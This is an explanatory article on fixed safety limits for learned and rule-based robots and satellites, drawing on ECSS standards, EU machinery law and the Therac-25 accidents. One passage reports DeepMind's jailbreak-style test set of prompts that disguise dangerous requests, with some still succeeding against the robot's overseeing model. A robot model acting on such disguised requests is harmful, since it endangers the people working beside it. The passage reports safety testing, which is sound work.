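# Hard-coded safety constraints in autonomous machines: factory robots and satellites

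## Automatic machines, autonomous machines and safety constraints

A hard-coded safety constraint is a limit on a machine's behaviour that the machine's own control system cannot change. Two very simple examples are the fuse in a plug and the switch that stops an industrial press when someone opens its guard. Engineers built such limits into machinery long before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence, and factory robots and satellites commonly have several. The subject has become more pressing because some of these machines now make movements that no engineer wrote down. They run on learned models, which are programs that a computer adjusted using examples until they performed well.

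The *controller* is the software or circuit that determines what the machine does next to carry out its task. A *safety constraint* is a condition on the machine's state or outputs that must hold whatever commands the controller issues. For example, a robot arm must stand still while the gate of its enclosure is open. The constraint is *hard-coded* if neither the controller nor ordinary users can change it while the machine is in service. The manufacturer's engineers can often change it, and so can the people who operate a satellite from the ground.

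### The control loop

A machine that runs by itself repeats a short cycle called a control loop. Sensors measure something, the controller works out a response, and actuators (motors, valves, heaters) carry it out. The sensors then measure the result. Engineers call these steps sensing, deciding and acting. When a thermostat set to 20 degrees reads 18, it closes a relay to start the boiler, and when it reads 20, it opens the relay. A robot arm runs the same kind of loop many times a second, measuring joint angles and adjusting motor currents. On a satellite, cameras that recognise stars can measure the craft's orientation, and spinning wheels inside the body turn it.

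The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), in which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations write common standards, describes control in much the same terms. In ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), a control function keeps one or more parameters within specified limits. It normally consists of measurements and responses linked by an algorithm or a set of rules. Automatic and autonomous machines differ in where the link between measurements and responses comes from.

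A safety constraint usually takes effect at the last step of the loop. A separate device can block any command from the controller before it reaches the motor, replace it with a milder one, or cut the motor's power. This device needs a small loop of its own, for example a sensor that detects an open gate and a relay that breaks the circuit. It needs no information about the task, so a gate switch on a welding robot works the same way whether the robot is welding car doors correctly or its program has gone completely wrong.

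### Automatic and autonomous

A machine is automatic when its designers fixed the response to each input, either by listing the responses or by writing a rule that determines them. A thermostat follows such a rule, and anyone who has the rule can work out the response to any temperature before that temperature occurs. A formula that sets a motor's current in proportion to the error in its position is also such a rule. A machine is autonomous when it selects actions that its designers did not specify in either way. Its designers chose a goal, a training method or a search procedure, which then produced the particular movements.

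The distinction between automatic and autonomous machines depends more on what the designers could know and check beforehand than on whether the machine is predictable in principle. A trained neural network whose internal numbers no longer change is, strictly speaking, also a fixed function, so its response to every possible camera image is settled by the time it leaves the laboratory. But the engineers did not choose those responses. They chose training data and a measure of success, and a computer adjusted a very large number of values until the outputs scored well. The practical way to find out how the network responds to a new image is to run it, and there are far too many possible images to try them all. The distinction is also a matter of degree. A conventional path planner, which searches for a collision-free route between two given points, produces routes that nobody listed, but they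 belong to a narrow and well-understood family.

Whether a person is directing the machine is a different question, and the two are easy to confuse. Four example machines help to keep them apart:

- Machine A is a welding robot behind a fence. A technician taught it a path point by point, and it repeats that path on every car body.
- Machine B is a robot arm run by a learned model. It picks loose parts out of a bin at a bench where people also work.
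- Machine C is a satellite that follows stored commands, which its operators upload in advance with a time attached to each.
- Machine D is a satellite steered by a neural network, which turns sensor readings into commands for the craft's actuators. Satellite flights by the German project LeLaR and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) have already tried learned control in orbit.

Machines A and C are automatic, and both run for long stretches outside direct human control. A can weld through the night in an empty hall, and C carries out its list while no ground station is in view. Machine B is autonomous, even if an engineer stands beside it for its first month with a hand on the stop button, because the engineer can stop a movement but did not choose it and may not see it coming. Machine D is both autonomous and outside direct human control, since no one listed its actions and no one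 can intervene during most of them.

A laboratory example shows how a robot can act without a list of programmed actions. When Google DeepMind (2026) introduced an earlier robot model in July, it described asking a humanoid robot to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walked to the table and picked up the can. The learned model generated the route to the table and the grip for the handle from the camera images and the instruction, and no engineer had programmed either one.

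A basic thermostat runs all winter with nobody directing it, and it is fully automatic. A thermostat that learns a household's habits and sets its own target temperature is partly autonomous, because it learns the target but still follows the designer's rule for switching the heating on and off. Many robots are layered in the same way. A learned model outputs a target position for the hand, and conventional motor controllers move it there.

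A spacecraft's safe mode is harder to classify, but a rule-based one is automatic under the definition given above, because people wrote every response beforehand. For example, if a reading stays beyond a set limit for several samples in a row, the software switches to the backup unit. When the on-board software finds a fault it cannot repair, the craft enters safe mode: it stops its normal work, secures its power and temperature, keeps its radio link open and waits for ground controllers. ECSS defines safe mode as one that guarantees the craft's safety, that the craft can sustain by itself for a specified period, and in which operators can always communicate with it. The period has to be much longer than ground controllers need to react. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends at least ten days more than the longest solar conjunction, when the Sun lies close to the line between Earth and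 the craft and disturbs the radio link. The craft may therefore spend weeks detecting and responding to faults by itself.

Space engineers would usually call it autonomous, which fits their own definitions. NASA's *HR-39*, a handbook page on crewed spacecraft, defines autonomy as the ability to operate independently of any Earth-based system. A crewed craft must be able to make itself safe even if it has lost contact and its crew is incapacitated. ECSS defines on-board autonomy as managing operations without intervention from the ground for a given period. Both definitions concern who controls the machine rather than how it arrives at its actions, so a thermostat on a space station could satisfy them.

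That usage isn't wrong, but it can mislead when people use evidence about machines that are autonomous in one sense to judge machines that are autonomous in the other. If a spacecraft has survived twenty years of faults "autonomously", that is good evidence for rule-based fault protection but hardly any evidence about a neural network.

### Scales of autonomy

ECSS uses four levels to grade how far a spacecraft carries out its mission by itself. The descriptions below follow the October 2025 revision, which replaced the 2008 edition. The examples are illustrative.

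| Level | How the mission runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Mainly under real-time control from the ground, with limited on-board capability for safety issues | An operator sends each camera command while the satellite passes overhead |
| E2 | The craft executes operations that the ground planned in advance and stored in an on-board scheduler | Machine C |
| E3 | The craft adapts its operations: events on board start stored procedures | A satellite closes a camera shutter when a sensor detects the Sun nearby |
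| E4 | The craft pursues goals and re-plans its own mission | A satellite with a list of sites to photograph draws up a new order when clouds move in |

On this scale, the line between automatic and autonomous falls roughly between E3 and E4. At E3 the craft responds to events, but people defined both the events and the procedures. At E4 it may assemble a sequence of operations that no one on the ground has seen. An ordinary search program can do this, so autonomy in this sense does not require neural networks or any other form of machine learning.

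Machine D fits the scale badly. If its neural network only turns the craft to the direction set by an uploaded schedule, the mission runs at E2, the same level as machine C, even though nobody can read the process that commands the actuators as a list of rules. The levels were designed to measure how much of the mission plan ground operators have handed over to the craft, so a low level does not show that anyone understands the controller well.

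Ground operators retain authority over a spacecraft even at a high level of autonomy. ECSS requires that they can enable and disable each autonomous function individually, whether it serves routine work or fault management. A function they have switched off in normal operation must stay off until they switch it on again. At the upper levels, the spacecraft chooses its next action itself, and operators lose the time in which they might have objected to it.

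For machines on the ground, the most important recent text on autonomy is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation. Its rules on risk assessment, ergonomics and control systems refer to machinery "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but it provides no scale for those levels. Its general list of 38 definitions includes basic terms such as "chains" and "ropes" but does not include autonomy.

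In all three places the phrase appears with another undefined expression, "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", which probably matters more because extra legal duties depend on it. It could be read as covering only machines that keep learning in service, which would exclude most learned controllers, because their makers train them and then freeze them. Intertek, a company that sells testing and certification, argues for a wider reading in *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025). It says a frozen model still counts, because the model's behaviour came from learning and it responds to new patterns. Intertek has a commercial interest in more products needing assessment, and its opinion is not binding, but the argument seems sound. The difficulty with machine B is that no one can list its responses, and this is still true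 after the model is frozen. On the wider reading, the expression covers B but not A, which matches the distinction between autonomous and automatic machines.

### Three senses of "hard-coded"

Engineers use "hard-coded" for at least three arrangements, and these differ a great deal in how much protection they give.

In programming, a hard-coded value is written into the program itself instead of a settings file. If a robot's maximum speed is hard-coded, no operator can raise it from a menu, but anyone who can install new software can, and so can a fault that overwrites the wrong piece of memory. Such a limit meets the definition of a hard-coded constraint if the controller cannot write to that part of the software and users cannot replace it. It does not meet the definition if a learned controller runs on the same computer with permission to alter files.

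"Hard-coded" can also mean that the program sits in memory that no one can rewrite. Some chips receive their contents during manufacture, and others can be written only once because writing permanently alters the circuit. An attacker who takes over the whole machine cannot edit the program, but neither can the manufacturer, so a mistake discovered after delivery stays until someone replaces the chip. The program may also depend on data that can be changed. For example, a program that compares a robot arm's speed with a limit will allow any speed if other software can falsify the speed reading or keep the program from running.

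A constraint that is hard-coded in the strictest sense is built into wiring or mechanics and involves no program. A steel stop keeps a joint from turning past a certain angle. A gate switch carries the current that holds the motor relay closed, so opening the gate cuts the power. This switch is a simple interlock, a device that prevents or stops a hazardous action unless a stated condition is met. Changing a physical limit takes tools and access to the machine, so normally nobody can change one on a satellite in orbit. Physical limits are also crude; a steel stop can limit an angle, but it cannot make an arm slow down as a person approaches, because that requires a sensor and some computation. They can also fail, for example when contacts weld together or brackets bend.

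On spacecraft, a limit that operators can change is sometimes better than the hardest form that could express it. ECSS requires that operators can switch off any on-board fault-protection function by radio command, except for passive hardware that nothing can override, such as fuses. They must also be able to change the thresholds that trigger fault detection, unless the mechanism is hardwired. This is probably because sensors age, so a threshold that was right at launch may be wrong five years later, and no technician can visit the spacecraft to fix it. A faulty detector that keeps shutting down a healthy unit could end a mission.

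ECSS calls for protection against unintended changes by ground operators, for example by requiring them to disable a lock before they can alter the value.

ECSS requires the on-board system to prevent "forbidden" mode changes, meaning switches between operating states for which the craft was not designed or whose preconditions do not hold. Ground operators must still be able to force these changes. ECSS expects them to do so only in exceptional circumstances, such as making a satellite inert at the end of its life, and notes that forcing such a change voids the safety requirements. The prohibition therefore binds the on-board software, but operators can override it. The Machinery Regulation, by contrast, bars both the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the machine's learning phase. The term "hard-coded"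 is therefore not very informative unless it is clear who cannot change the limit, and by what means.

### Learned control in factories in 2026

Machine A is still the usual kind of factory robot. *Már a kecskeméti Mercedes-gyárban is munkába álltak az ember alakú robotok* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business publication Világgazdaság, describes conventional robots as typically repeating predetermined movements and newer systems as recognising changes around them and adjusting. These newer systems have now worked on live production lines, so far on a trial basis.

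On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a new vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movement commands. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the laboratory's most capable model of this type. The laboratory tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on Apollo 2, a humanoid robot, at working car plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany.

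The job was kitting, which means taking loose parts from supply bins and laying them out in the order the cars on the line will need them. The work is repetitive and physically tiring, and it is awkward for a robot like machine A because loose parts never lie in the same position twice. *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that two models divided the work. A reasoning model tracked the workflow, and the action model moved the arms and hands to reach into the bin, pick up a metal bracket, place it in the container and correct gaps along the way.

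The robots succeeded 96 per cent of the time, a strong result for unlisted movements in a real plant. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica, DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last four percentage points to be difficult to gain. Carolina Parada, who leads the laboratory's robotics work, described a choice between the greatest accuracy at one job and the ability to do many. The model is available only to the company's robotics partners, and Világgazdaság describes both factory tests as experimental for now.

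The 96 per cent figure measures sorting, not the risk of injury. A robot arm can misplace a bracket without hurting anyone, or fill a tray correctly but pass too close to a technician's face. DeepMind reports separately on safety. The new model includes a method that checks the robot's reasoning during operation to avoid physical hazards. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), safe completion of tasks rose by 33 per cent with obstacles nearby and by 43 per cent with people nearby. Without the starting rates, we cannot tell how often the robot still did something unsafe.

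DeepMind also published a set of prompts that disguise dangerous requests as harmless ones, to test whether someone can talk a robot into a harmful action. Infobae reports 99.5 per cent resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that oversees the robot's decisions, and 82 per cent for its predecessor. UA.News reports 98.8 and 73.5 per cent, and says the set contains 1,500 prompts. The two accounts may refer to different measures. At 98.8 per cent, about 18 of the 1,500 prompts would still have worked.

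These safeguards are useful, but they are all part of the controlling software, so none of them is a hard-coded constraint. Their strength changes from one release to the next, as the reported gains show. The new model also runs on cloud servers, which delays the processing of commands, according to UA.News. A limit that has to hold within a fraction of a second, or while the network is down, must be implemented on the robot itself.

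## Deciding whether a machine needs a fixed constraint

A fixed limit has a price. Someone has to design it, prove that it works and maintain it, and it will sometimes stop a machine that was doing nothing wrong. A mistake in the limit also stays in place until engineers correct it, because the controller cannot. The case for a hard-coded constraint that works independently of the controller rests on five premises:

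1. The controller can cause serious harm.
2. No one can show that the controller is safe enough by itself.
3. No person can step in soon enough to prevent the harm.
4. A simple condition separates the harmful actions from the harmless ones.
5. Enforcing that condition prevents more harm than it causes.

Serious harm here means injury to people and, for a satellite, also the loss of the craft or a collision that endangers other craft. Leaving the constraint out is hard to justify if all five premises hold. If any premise is false, another measure usually works better.

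### When a premise fails

Some machines are too weak to hurt anyone. A desktop robot arm that moves plastic test tubes of salt water might have motors so weak that a person can hold it still with one finger. Its controller may be a learned model that nobody understands, but the worst it can do is spill a sample. A separate speed limiter would only add cost and another part that can break. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers first to eliminate hazards through design or, where that is impossible, minimise them. They must then add protective measures against the remaining risks and, finally, inform users about any risks that are left. An interlock is a protective measure, so a designer should ask whether the motors need to be so strong before asking how to restrain them.

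A fence can also make the first premise false by keeping people away from a dangerous machine. Machine A, the welding robot, could kill someone, but its controller cannot injure anyone if bolted panels surround the robot and technicians enter once a year with the power disconnected. The Machinery Regulation accepts fixed guards around moving parts if the guards open only with tools. If people use a gate in the fence every day, the robot can reach someone again, so the gate needs an interlock.

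The second premise fails for very simple controllers. A clamp that responds to four on-off sensors and has no memory has only sixteen possible combinations of inputs, so an engineer can test them all in an afternoon. Its parts can still wear out, but the sensible remedy is to build that one controller from reliable, duplicated parts. Machine B's inputs are camera images, so nobody can test them all, and a long run without accidents is weak evidence about rare but severe failures.

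Human supervision is enough where harm develops slowly. Some satellites use weak electric thrusters to raise their orbits over several months. If the thrust points in slightly the wrong direction, the error builds up over hours or days, so ground controllers who check the orbit daily can correct it by radio. But a robot arm moving at one metre per second travels half a metre in the time an attentive person needs to react, which is about half a second. People also don't stay attentive all day. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to avoid monitoring tasks that need lengthy concentration, and it allows emergency stop devices only as a backup to other safeguards. Relying on a person to watch machine B and press an emergency stop would therefore be unlikely to satisfy the regulation.

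In some cases, there is no simple condition for a fixed constraint to check. If a laboratory robot pours water into concentrated acid, the mixture can boil and spatter, whereas slowly pouring the acid into water is normal practice. The arm makes the same movement in both cases, so no limit on its speed, force or position can block one without blocking the other. It would be better to have a chemist approve each recipe, or to stock the robot's shelf only with liquids that are safe to mix in any order. A controller that identifies the liquids more reliably would also help.

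Enforcing a fixed constraint can be dangerous. If a safety relay cuts the power to a humanoid robot while it is walking, the robot may fall on the person the relay was meant to protect. The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops to work without creating additional risks, and it exempts machines on which such a stop would not lessen the risk. For a walking robot, it may be safer to keep people out of falling distance or improve the controller's balance. A fixed limit could still be worthwhile if it triggered a gentler response, such as crouching before the power goes off.

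Each of these examples concerns one hazard, but a single machine usually has several. The humanoid that should not lose power mid-step could still have a fixed limit on how hard its hands can squeeze. Designers therefore need to check the five premises separately for each hazard.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from radiotherapy in the 1980s. Two related treatment machines, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, had the same software error, but only the Therac-20 had independent hardware that caught it. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, correspondence and the records of US and Canadian regulators.

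The Therac-20 and Therac-25 could both treat a tumour with either an electron beam or X-rays. The Canadian company AECL and a French firm, CGR, developed the Therac-20 from an older machine that worked without a computer. They added a computer to make it more convenient to use but kept the original safety hardware, including mechanical interlocks and circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL then designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven Therac-25s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from them.

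The two best-understood accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the patient needed electrons, and quickly changed the entry to "e". One part of the program had already read the first entry and did not detect the change while it was setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds. Another part detected the change and positioned the equipment in the beam's path for electrons. This left the machine set up partly for X-rays and partly for electrons, and the software apparently had no check that compared the two settings.

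The screen showed "beam ready", but when the operator started the radiation treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was much too low. She was used to frequent pauses that had only ever caused delays, so she pressed the key to continue. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations indicated that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same error injured a second patient, who died within a month.

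No supervisor could have prevented this Therac-25 accident. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, but even with both working, the operator would have had less than a second to react. An interlock shut off the beam after about 0.3 seconds, which was too late, whereas the Therac-20's circuits kept the beam from coming on at all.

AECL had little basis for its confidence in the controller. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number. The analysis apparently excluded programming errors. In September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machines and told users that the hazard rate had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. That December, a modified machine injured a patient in Yakima,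 Washington.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, worked with a Therac-20 that students used to learn radiation therapy. When a new class arrived, it sometimes blew fuses and tripped breakers three times a week, then not at all for months. After the Tyler accidents, Borger experimented and found that certain ways of editing the treatment data blew the fuses, because of the same error that had caused those accidents. Leveson and Turner explain that the error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. They report no injuries from it on that machine.

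In Chicago the dangerous error occurred repeatedly and the older hardware blocked it, which is strong evidence that an independent limit can contain a fault its designers knew nothing about. This evidence does not depend on counting accidents. However, the comparison was not a real experiment, because the machines also differed in layout and energy and were not assigned to hospitals at random. It also covers only the error behind the Tyler deaths, so it does not prove that the older hardware would have prevented all six overdoses.

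Independent limits can also hide defects, as the Chicago machine showed. Its fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired it, but for a long time no one traced the cause. The hardware kept patients safe, so the software defect went unnoticed. AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing. The Therac-25 lacked the protective hardware, and there the defect harmed patients. Engineers who fit a fixed limit should therefore record each time it acts and find out why.

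AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 and added hardware safeguards against software errors. Some thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in use. A relay that waits for a command from the main computer offers little protection when that computer is at fault.

### Objections to fixed limits

Engineers can only write rules for situations they have thought of, and the accident record suggests that they overlook many. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents have come from mistakes in the requirements, such as omissions or mishandled conditions, and the Therac-25 was unusual in that coding errors played a part. A fixed constraint is also a requirement, so it can have the same kinds of gaps.

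However, a constraint does not have to anticipate every cause of an accident. The designers of the Therac-20's circuits only needed to know that the beam must stay off unless the equipment was set up correctly for it, and did not have to foresee that an operator might type quickly. A controller can go wrong in a practically unlimited number of ways, but a robot arm can injure someone in fairly few, by striking, crushing, cutting or burning them. The objection still applies to hazards that nobody listed, because a fixed limit gives no protection against those.

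A more practical complaint is that a fixed limit can cause needless stops. If a scanner halts machine B twenty times in an eight-hour shift and each restart takes a minute, the bench loses about four per cent of its working time, and someone may eventually tape over the scanner. The Machinery Regulation requires that guards and protective devices not be easy to bypass, but a badly chosen limit still gives people a reason to try.

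With the Therac machines, the number of stops seems to have mattered less than what users had to do to clear them. Operators of the Therac-25 could dismiss a pause with one keystroke, and they learned to do it. The Therac-20 also stopped often in Chicago, but its users could not override a blown fuse from the keyboard. If people can clear a stop without finding out what caused it, they will learn to do so when false alarms are frequent.

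Stopping a machine can also be dangerous. A satellite that shuts down its thrusters because of a faulty sensor reading may fail to avoid a piece of debris. The fifth premise covers such cases, and designers should estimate the harm from false alarms along with the harm the limit prevents. If false alarms would do more harm than the limit prevents, designers can often choose a better threshold or a milder response before giving up on the limit.

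The objection gaining the most support is that a learned controller may avoid hazards better than any crude limit. A model that sees a technician reaching for a dropped bracket can steer around the hand, while a fixed limit can only slow or stop the arm. Google DeepMind reported a 43 per cent gain in tasks that its robot completed safely near people, which shows that this ability is improving quickly.

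A machine can usually have both a learned model that avoids collisions and a fixed limit that acts only when the model has failed to keep its distance. A good model will seldom reach the limit, so the limit will have little effect on the machine's normal work. The two conflict only when the limit would block a manoeuvre that reduces the danger, such as when a speed cap keeps an arm from pulling away quickly enough from someone who has stumbled towards it. Designers then have to compare how often the cap would cause an injury with how often it would prevent one. A high average score for the model does not settle that comparison, because the cap is there for the rare occasions when the model is badly wrong.

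### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. There is no transition period, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). Section 1.2.1 of the Regulation's Annex III, on the safety and reliability of control systems, comes closest to a legal duty to fit fixed constraints. It sets out results that the manufacturer must achieve, but does not prescribe a separate safety device.

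Some of these requirements apply to every machine. Hardware faults, faults or errors in the control system's logic, and reasonably foreseeable human mistakes must not lead to hazardous situations. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, the control system must also withstand foreseeable attacks by outsiders. The manufacturer of a simple clamp can comply by finding and removing the errors, but the maker of machine B cannot, because no one can list everything its model might do. The practical way to keep the model's errors from endangering people is to put a limit outside the model.

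The manufacturer must define the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Section 1.2.1 also bans hazardous changes to settings or rules, even while the machine is learning. Because the ban covers only hazardous changes, Machine B may keep adjusting its grip on slippery brackets, but it may not relearn the distance at which it stops for a hand. The simplest way to comply is to store safety settings where the learning process cannot write to them, which makes them hard-coded in the sense used here.

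Three further duties apply to control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- They must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs safety functions, it must be possible to record data on its safety-related decisions. The data has to be kept for a year, so that national authorities can check compliance if they give reasons for asking.
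- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

The movement space is easy to turn into a fixed limit, because a separate device can measure joint angles and compare them with a boundary. The task is harder to limit this way. If machine B picks up a knife that someone left in the parts bin, no ordinary sensor can detect that the arm has stopped doing its job. A manufacturer can approximate the task with measurable conditions, such as a maximum weight, but will have to rely on the controller for the rest. A simple condition therefore cannot fully express the legal requirement. Under the Machinery Regulation, where the state of the art does not permit a manufacturer to meet an objective, the machine must come as close to it as possible.

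Under Section 1.2.1, the machine must also not start unexpectedly, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once it has received the command. Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command. Nothing the machine is holding may fall or fly off, so a stop that cuts power to a gripper can itself break the rules.

Official guidance on these provisions was incomplete as of 11 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by a company that sells compliance software. The European Commission's expert group had endorsed provisional explanations of Annex III's rules on corruption and of two related points in section 1.2.1, but the editors had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI-based safety functions.

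### Third-party assessment of learned safety components

The regulation requires outside assessment for six categories of product, which are listed in the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023). Four are conventional, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, and machinery with embedded systems of that kind. Both categories apply only if the learned system ensures a safety function. The assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to do these assessments. For some other high-risk machinery, manufacturers may declare conformity themselves if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that this option is not available for the six categories.

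The decision depends on what the learned system is for. Suppose machine B's learned model picks parts, while a conventional laser scanner and a relay stop the arm when a person comes too close. Neither of the two machine-learning categories covers machine B, because no learned system performs a safety function. If the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a neural network that recognises hands, a notified body has to assess the network, but not the whole robot. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limit the examination of an embedded system to the system itself.

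This gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep their safety limits simple and separate from the learned model. It may also tempt them to describe a learned collision-avoidance feature as a performance improvement so that it does not count as a safety function. In the *Joint industry position*, industry groups asked the Commission to postpone the assessment of both machine-learning categories by at least 24 months.

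The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changes which law governs AI in machinery but does not grant that postponement. Previously, a learned safety component could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 27 July 2026, the AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems have no longer applied directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are supplementary rules it adopts under powers granted by the main law. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until suitable standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

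The omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. A component performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant only for automation or convenience. But the definition of a safety component still includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety, so describing a component as a convenience feature may not be enough to avoid the rules.

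EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French occupational risk body, describes the aim as reorganising obligations without eliminating them. The European Trade Union Confederation is less confident. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, it imagines a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a pedestrian, so the emergency brake never engages and no record shows why. It warns that workers will lack AI-specific safeguards until the delegated acts arrive.

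That warning is partly right. Section 1.2.1 contains nothing comparable to the AI Act's rules on training data, and nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry those rules over. But the section will already require manufacturers to enable recording of safety-related decisions in self-evolving systems, though it would not give the forklift driver a right to see the data. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so those duties would not have applied to machinery before then even if it had stayed under the Act.

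Hardly any of this applies to satellites. ISO 10218-1, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, excludes robots used in space. The Machinery Regulation does not list spacecraft among its exclusions, but its safety requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, and nobody works near a satellite in orbit. The designers of machines C and D take their requirements mainly from space standards such as those of ECSS, from contracts and from launch-site rules.

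### The five questions applied to machines A to D

| Question | A: welding robot behind a fence | B: learned arm near people | C: satellite with stored commands | D: satellite steered by a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the controller cause serious harm? | Yes, to anyone inside the fence | Yes, to people at the bench | Yes: loss of the craft, a collision, or injury to technicians before launch | Yes, as for C |
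| Can anyone show that it is safe enough by itself? | The path, yes; hardware faults and unexpected starts, no | No | Mostly, if ground staff simulate every upload | No |
| Can a person step in soon enough? | No | No | Only for slow faults or during radio contact | Only for slow faults or during radio contact |
| Does a simple condition separate harmful from harmless actions? | Yes: the gate is closed | For speed, force and position; not for the object in its grip | For battery charge or temperature; not for whether a manoeuvre is wise | For spin rate or the angle to the Sun; not for every steering decision |
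| Does enforcing it prevent more harm than it causes? | Yes | Usually, though a stopped arm can pin someone | Usually, unless it interrupts a collision-avoidance manoeuvre | Only if something else can take over the steering |

Machine A needs an interlock on its gate. It does not need a device that supervises its welding path, because the path is known and a wrong movement inside a closed fence damages only equipment.

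The case for fixed limits is stronger for Machine B than for the other factory robot. The limits should cover its speed, force and reach. They cannot cover what it picks up, so the factory should also keep sharp or hot objects out of the bin.

Machine C needs fixed limits even though it is fully automatic and people wrote every command. Checks on the ground can miss a wrong command, and the craft may be out of contact when that command runs. Before launch, technicians working near the craft's thrusters also need protection from an accidental firing.

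Machine D adds a neural network controller that no one can check completely, which strengthens the case for a limit but makes the limit harder to enforce. When a relay cuts the power to machine B, the arm can brake and stay where it is, but a satellite that loses its steering keeps turning at the same rate, and its solar panels may drift away from the Sun. So blocking the network's commands is useful only if D also carries a simpler, rule-based controller that can take over the steering.

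## Turning a hazard into a limit a machine can check

A safety device can only compare a measurement with a value chosen beforehand, such as a distance of 1.45 metres, so it cannot carry out an instruction like "do not hurt anyone". To turn that aim into a value the device can check, engineers list the hazards, trace how the machine could cause each one, choose a quantity that a sensor can measure, and set a limit on it. They then add a margin, because sensor readings contain errors and every machine takes time to stop.

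### Tracing a hazard to its causes

The list of hazards comes partly from accidents with similar machines and partly from standards. ISO 10218-2 is the international standard for complete robot installations. *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), an article by the industrial switch maker IDEC, reports that the standard's list of significant hazards grew from three pages to eight in the 2025 edition. For machine B, the list would include the arm striking someone, pinning a hand against the bench and dropping a part on a foot.

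One way to find the causes is a fault tree, which works backwards from the accident. Suppose the accident is that machine A moves while a technician is inside its fence. This can happen only if the gate is open and the motors still have power. The motors keep their power if the gate switch sticks or the relay contacts weld together. If each fault occurs in one of every 10,000 gate openings, the interlock fails in about two of every 10,000. At ten openings per working day, that is roughly once every two years, which is far too often. Adding a second switch and relay that can also cut the power would reduce the calculated rate to about once in 10,000 years. But the calculation assumes that nothing can disable both sets at the same time, as a burst water pipe might.

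Fault trees work well for accidents caused by broken parts, but less well for those in which every part does what its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to cover both kinds. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to perform it at all, to perform it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or too late.

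For machine D, one such action is "turn the camera towards the next target". If the craft doesn't turn, the camera may keep pointing at a spot that the Sun is approaching. If it does turn, the camera may sweep across the Sun on its way between two safe directions. If the turn ends too soon, the camera may come to rest facing the Sun. Nothing has broken in any of these cases. The analysis shows that the limit has to apply during the whole turn, not just to the final direction. This analysis works for a neural network because the analyst doesn't need to know why the network might issue a bad command.

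### Choosing something to measure

A measured quantity stands in for the hazard, and it usually misses some cases.

| Hazard | Quantity a device can measure | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A strikes someone inside the fence | Whether the gate is closed | A technician who is still inside when a colleague shuts the gate |
| Machine B strikes someone | Distance between the arm and the nearest person | Someone hidden behind a crate |
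| Machine B pins a hand | Force at the arm's joints | A sharp part, which can cut with very little force |
| Machine C runs out of power | Battery voltage | An old battery whose voltage holds up until it is nearly empty |
| Sunlight damages machine D's camera | Angle between the camera and the Sun | Sunlight reflected from another part of the craft |

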